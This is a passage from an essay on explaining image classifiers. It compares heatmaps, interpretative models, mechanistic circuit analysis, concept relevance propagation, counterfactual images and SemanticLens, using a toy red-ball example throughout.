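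Some heatmaps do distinguish the two ball classifiers. With a mid-grey baseline, integrated gradients give each ball pixel 0.5 and each corner −0.5 for the colour classifier, but −0.5 and 1.5 for the shape classifier. A heatmap of the green ball would also distinguish them, because it is blank for the colour classifier and bright on the ball for the shape classifier. So the argument holds for a single heatmap, but a well-chosen set of heatmaps can tell the classifiers apart. However, someone who thinks to try a green ball can compare the two labels without any heatmap.

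### Knowing why and understanding why

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez supports the claim that understanding involves other cases. He describes a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the planet but has never thought about the mechanism. This person knows why the planet is warming, yet can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. According to Páez, this knowledge is not enough for understanding. The test comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who ties explanation to questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

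Few people could pass this test completely for anything complicated, so it makes more sense to treat understanding as a matter of degree. A student who has learned Newton's laws understands falling objects better than before, though less well than a physicist who works on relativity. This weakens the argument's conclusion. A heatmap that marks the snow behind a wolf lets a person answer at least one question about a different case, namely what might happen without the snow. People in the user experiments did learn this about huskies and wolves, though they learned nothing comparable about two species of fox.

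Knowing the grounds for a classifier's outputs is useful mainly for cases outside the usual range, which are often the cases people worry about. Within that range, a person may be able to predict the outputs without knowing the grounds. Suppose that in all the images the shape classifier is usually given, every ball is red and nothing else is. Someone who believes that the classifier responds to colour will predict every output for these images correctly, but will be wrong about the grounds. The mistake will lead to a wrong prediction only when the classifier is given something unusual, such as a green ball.

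### When the marked pixels look like something

A heatmap shows a little more than places and weights, because people see it over a photograph and so also see what is at each place. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) builds on this point with an LRP heatmap of a handwritten 2, in which the marked pixels themselves look like a 2. For Zednik, the explanation is that the network output "2" and not "7" because the image shows a 2. He adds the condition that the marked pixels must together look like some recognisable feature of the world. Networks often rely on subtle features that nobody can name, and then a heatmap is of limited use.

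The red ball meets this condition twice, because it looks like something red and like something round. A resemblance can also come from the image rather than from what the network has learned. For example, guided backpropagation still marked the shape of a digit when the network had memorised random labels. So a recognisable heatmap helps the viewer propose a reason for the decision, but the viewer still has to test it.

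The problem is worse for images than for tables of data. In a loan application, an attribution belongs to a named feature such as income, so the user knows what kind of information affected the result. A pixel has only a position and a colour, so the user has to infer what the highlighted pixels represent.

### Four questions and the people who ask them

Zednik doesn't expect one technique to satisfy everyone. A system is opaque only to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain its behaviour for their purposes. He sorts explanations by the question they answer, using a scheme adapted from David Marr, who studied vision in people and animals.

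| Question | What an answer describes | Who mostly asks | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | which outputs follow from which inputs | people who enter the data | heatmaps |
| Why does it do that? | the regularity in the world that the outputs follow | people who act on the output, examiners, people affected by it | heatmaps with recognisable features, LIME |
| How does it do that? | the steps between input and output | developers | feature detectors, diagnostic classifiers |
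| Where does it happen? | the hardware that carries out the steps | developers | feature detectors, in some cases |

In this scheme, a heatmap is a detailed answer to a what-question and sometimes an answer to a why-question. Answering a how-question requires evidence from inside the network. Zednik cites a study by Bau and colleagues of a network that generates pictures of churches as an example. When they switched off units that responded to trees, the pictures had fewer trees but were otherwise of the same quality. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between units and trees, because the researchers changed the units and observed the effect.

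Some networks spread a feature across many units. Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. One possible strategy finishes each bracket first, so after reading the 3 the network would hold 2 − 3 = −1. Another keeps a running total and flips signs as needed, so the network would instead hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained a second network, called a diagnostic classifier, to read these intermediate values from the activations, and the results fitted the running-total strategy better. The method can show which information is present, but Zednik notes that it offers no obvious way to change the system's behaviour.

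The scheme assigns questions to people too neatly. An examiner who wants to know why the red ball was classified as a toy is asking a why-question, but can't answer it from the heatmap. LIME, which Zednik suggests when heatmaps fail, would treat the ball as one superpixel and give it the same weight for both classifiers. The examiner has to test new images or look inside the network, and Zednik regards looking inside as mainly the developer's job.

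### Is a short reason good enough?

An explanation of a single result may be enough for most people. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that explanations which are incomplete, and even unfaithful to the network's calculations, are broadly the right ones to aim for. He is concerned with people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. If a council bans tall buildings, a statement that it wants to protect the area's recreational facilities is far more useful to them than scans of its members' brains during the vote. Courts and employers accept such reasons from people, whose brains are no easier to inspect than neural networks. Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that does a person's job.

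Zerilli thinks an explanation often suffices if it is brief and lets people predict the system's behaviour much better than chance. Prediction tests the stated reason, because if those factors really produced the decision, they should produce it again. His main example is the classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow. One can state its reason as a belief, "snow in an image indicates a wolf", and anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing the classifier's weights.

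Zerilli includes heatmaps among the techniques that can reveal such beliefs. But the heatmap for the red ball fits both "red things are toys" and "round things are toys", and people would predict different outputs for a green ball depending on which belief they chose. The heatmap is therefore not good enough by Zerilli's own standard, and he accepts that deeper explanations are necessary where short ones don't allow reliable prediction. He also accepts that people can't always judge a reason once they have it. For example, one system found that patients with asthma recovered better from pneumonia, most likely because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the system relied on asthma couldn't tell whether to trust its advice.

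His standard also permits explanations that predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose a model estimates the risk of reoffending from age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. Zerilli writes that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores. That is reasonable for someone who wants to expose discrimination, but a developer who took the explanation literally would look for a race variable to remove and find none.

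### A second model as a map of the first

Páez distinguishes understanding why a system made a decision from understanding the system itself, which requires a grasp of how its parts depend on one another. He considers heatmaps and LIME functional devices, which relate inputs to outputs without showing how the system works inside. He argues that people need an interpretative model, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network, and that without one they can't properly understand single decisions either.

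Such a model doesn't have to be literally true. Páez compares it with an underground map, which distorts distances and tunnel routes but must show the right lines, stations and connections. A good interpretative model fits the network closely enough for its purpose, comes with a clear statement of where it stops being reliable, and is simple enough for its intended users. Páez notes that researchers have neglected even basic questions, such as how long people need to understand such a model.

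However, one model can reproduce another's outputs by using the wrong features. Suppose the available images show only red balls and blue squares. The rule "if it is red, it is a toy" then agrees with the shape classifier on every image, although the shape classifier does not use colour. The error shows only if someone tests the rule on a different kind of image, such as a green ball. For photographs, a decision tree over thousands of pixel values is also unreadable. A readable tree needs named features such as "red" or "round", and someone has to establish that the network uses them.

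### Simplified or simply wrong?

Páez's tolerance for inaccurate models follows scientific practice. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract each other. No such molecules exist, but students who learn the law understand gases better. Philosophers call such falsehoods idealisations. Idealisations make a model simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as negligible, and keep attention on the pattern that matters for the question.

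One can defend LIME in the same way. Nobody believes the network really works like LIME's linear model, but the model is simple, greys out the regions that made little difference, and concentrates on images similar to the original. This is a good answer to the complaint that an explanation must be worthless if it works differently from the network or sometimes disagrees with it, because that standard would make most scientific models worthless too.

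The defence depends on the falsehood being harmless for the question being asked. Physicists have measured how far real gases depart from the ideal gas law, know roughly when the departures become large, and can add correction terms. A heatmap that leaves out many tiny contributions is an idealisation in this sense, because adding them back would bring it closer to the full account.

The z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" are nearly identical, so they do not explain, even roughly, why the network favoured one class over the other. More detail would not help, since almost nothing in them depends on the class. The defence could still apply to a more modest claim, that such heatmaps show in simplified form which parts of the image the network responds to. The heatmaps would then need a different label, because users normally see them presented as the explanation of one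 class.

Even a faithful heatmap can mark a factor as negligible when it isn't. The shape classifier's heatmap assigns zero to the black corners around the red ball, but brightening them until the ball becomes a red square lowers the score from 5 to 1. The zero is correct in that blackening the corners would change nothing, since they are already black. But a user may wrongly conclude that the corners don't matter. This mistake is less likely with the gas law, whose limits are known.

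### Looking for the parts of the machine

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that no collection of separate explanations will be enough to understand how a network works. They want researchers to study trained networks as biologists study organisms, by finding the parts that do a particular job and working out how those parts interact.

CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on the fruit. A heatmap that marked the label would show where the error came from but not why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. People who know about these neurons can predict that other labels will cause similar errors.

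The most detailed case that Kästner and Crook discuss comes from Olah and colleagues, who studied the image classifier InceptionV1:

1. They generated images that strongly activate each neuron in the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines or curves.
2. They traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the pixels. Simple edge filters feed into early line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and slight curves, and these feed into the curve detectors.
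3. They tested the curve neurons on artificial curves, to rule out that the neurons only recognised particular curved objects. The neurons responded whatever the colour or filling.
4. They set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, following their own description, and it responded to images much as the original did.

The last step is much stronger evidence than a plausible picture, because a wrong description would probably have produced a circuit that behaved differently. This kind of analysis would immediately distinguish the two ball classifiers, since one has weights only for red and the other has negative weights at the corners.

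But the curve circuit has about 50,000 of the network's several million parameters, and it covers only curve detection. It doesn't explain what makes InceptionV1 label a photograph "boat". Kästner and Crook reply to this kind of worry that researchers can look for patterns that recur across a network instead of examining every parameter. They add that software may automate part of the work and that findings may carry over from one network to another. They concede that whether a large network divides into parts that people can describe is an empirical question. They recommend the effort mainly where the stakes are high, and they see heatmaps as tools within such an investigation.

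### Avoiding the black box

Rudin shares this dissatisfaction but draws a different conclusion. Kästner and Crook quote her complaint that explanation methods "do not provide enough detail to understand what the black box is doing". In 2019 she recommended that, where the stakes are high, we stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can follow from the start. This is hard to argue with if a hospital can predict a risk equally well with a short list of rules, because the rules are the decision procedure and the explanation therefore cannot differ from the model.

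The choice is harder for images. Linear models do poorly at recognising photographs, and Páez cites the observation that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Some image classifiers decide by comparing parts of an image with learned examples, which is closer to how a person might reason. But a user who sees that the classifier matched a new ball to a stored red ball can't tell whether it matched the colour or the shape.

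### Finding out what the network saw

Several newer methods try to supply what heatmaps lack. Achtibat and colleagues introduced one of them, concept relevance propagation, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2023). It extends LRP to address what the network responded to at a place the heatmap marks.

Suppose a third classifier uses both properties of the ball. It has one hidden neuron for redness and another for roundness, and LRP gives them relevances of 3 and 2. Ordinary LRP passes both amounts down to the pixels and adds them, so each of the five ball pixels gets 1. Concept relevance propagation passes down the relevance of one neuron at a time and sets the others to zero:

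| | Relevance of the neuron | Each ball pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Redness neuron only | 3 | 0.6 |
| Roundness neuron only | 2 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 5 | 1 |

The separate heatmaps add up to the ordinary one, but now the user can see that redness accounted for 60% of the score.

The neurons in a real network are not labelled with the concepts they stand for. For each neuron, the method therefore shows the images from a collection in which that neuron received the most relevance. If these are red cars, red flowers and red balls, the neuron probably stands for redness. Achtibat and colleagues select images by relevance because a neuron can be highly active without contributing to the decision. They also combine the results into a "concept atlas", which shows the most relevant concept in each region of an image.

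The names are still a person's interpretation. If the collection contains red balls but no other red or round things, the example images for both neurons will look the same. A neuron may also respond to several unrelated things. The method also has the faults of its propagation rule. With the z⁺ rule throughout, the relative relevance of neurons many layers below the output would hardly depend on the class, so separating them wouldn't explain why the result was "cat" rather than "spaniel".

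For these reasons, an intervention such as Kauffmann and colleagues' removal of CLIP's text-sensitive feature maps is better evidence than a convincing set of example images.

### Asking for a different picture

A counterfactual image shows how the input would have to change for the output to change. The basic method looks for an image x′ that reaches a target score and stays close to the original x:

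minimise λ · (f(x′) − target)² + distance(x, x′)

Here λ controls how strictly x′ must reach the target. For the red ball, the target is the threshold of 3, below which the label changes. Distance is Euclidean, and all values stay between 0 and 1. For the colour classifier, the nearest image that reaches the target has a darker ball, with its red values reduced from 1 to 0.6. For the shape classifier, the ball darkens only to about 0.88, and the corners change from black to a very dark grey of about 0.12. So the two classifiers have different counterfactual images, although they have the same heatmap.

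In this example, the shape classifier's change is fainter because it spreads over more values. A photograph has many thousands of values, so the smallest sufficient change may be invisible noise, from which a person can learn nothing about colour or shape. Researchers therefore often use a generative network to keep the altered picture realistic.

DeGrave and colleagues used a generator to redraw chest X-rays so that they resembled the other class. A generator tends to change every feature associated with that class, so a redrawn image suggests several possible cues at once. Researchers still have to edit each cue separately to measure its effect.

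Counterfactual images got better ratings than heatmaps in one of the user studies, but each shows the classifier's result for only one other case, and the algorithm chooses that case. Neither of the nearest images for the ball shows a green ball, although most people would want to try one.

### Searching the steps in between

SemanticLens (Dreyer and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*) makes it easier to find out what the parts of a network do. The method collects example images for each component, such as a neuron, and feeds them to a large pretrained model such as CLIP. That model turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for things with similar meanings. Each component thus gets its own list, which can be compared with the lists for words and pictures.

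A user can then search for components by typing a word. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, one for redness and one for roundness, and a neuron's examples average to (0.9, 0.1). The neuron's cosine similarity is 0.99 to the word "red", at (1, 0), and 0.11 to "round", at (0, 1), so a search for "red" would list it near the top. The user doesn't have to look through thousands of neurons one by one, which is largely how Olah and colleagues studied the early layers of InceptionV1.

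Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to compare the components of skin cancer classifiers with the checklist that doctors use for melanoma: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. They also found components that respond to spurious cues, and identified the training images those cues came from. An auditor can use this method to search for a cue that no heatmap has shown, but must either think of the right word to search for or inspect the components that match nothing on the checklist.

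To explain how a classifier arrives at "melanoma", one needs more than labels for its components. Relevance scores or traced connections have to show how much each component contributes and which components feed into it. The labels can also be wrong. If a neuron's examples are apples with the word "phone" stuck to them, CLIP may well place the neuron near "phone", for the same reason that it misclassified the apple. One can check the label without relying on CLIP by switching the neuron off and recording which outputs change.
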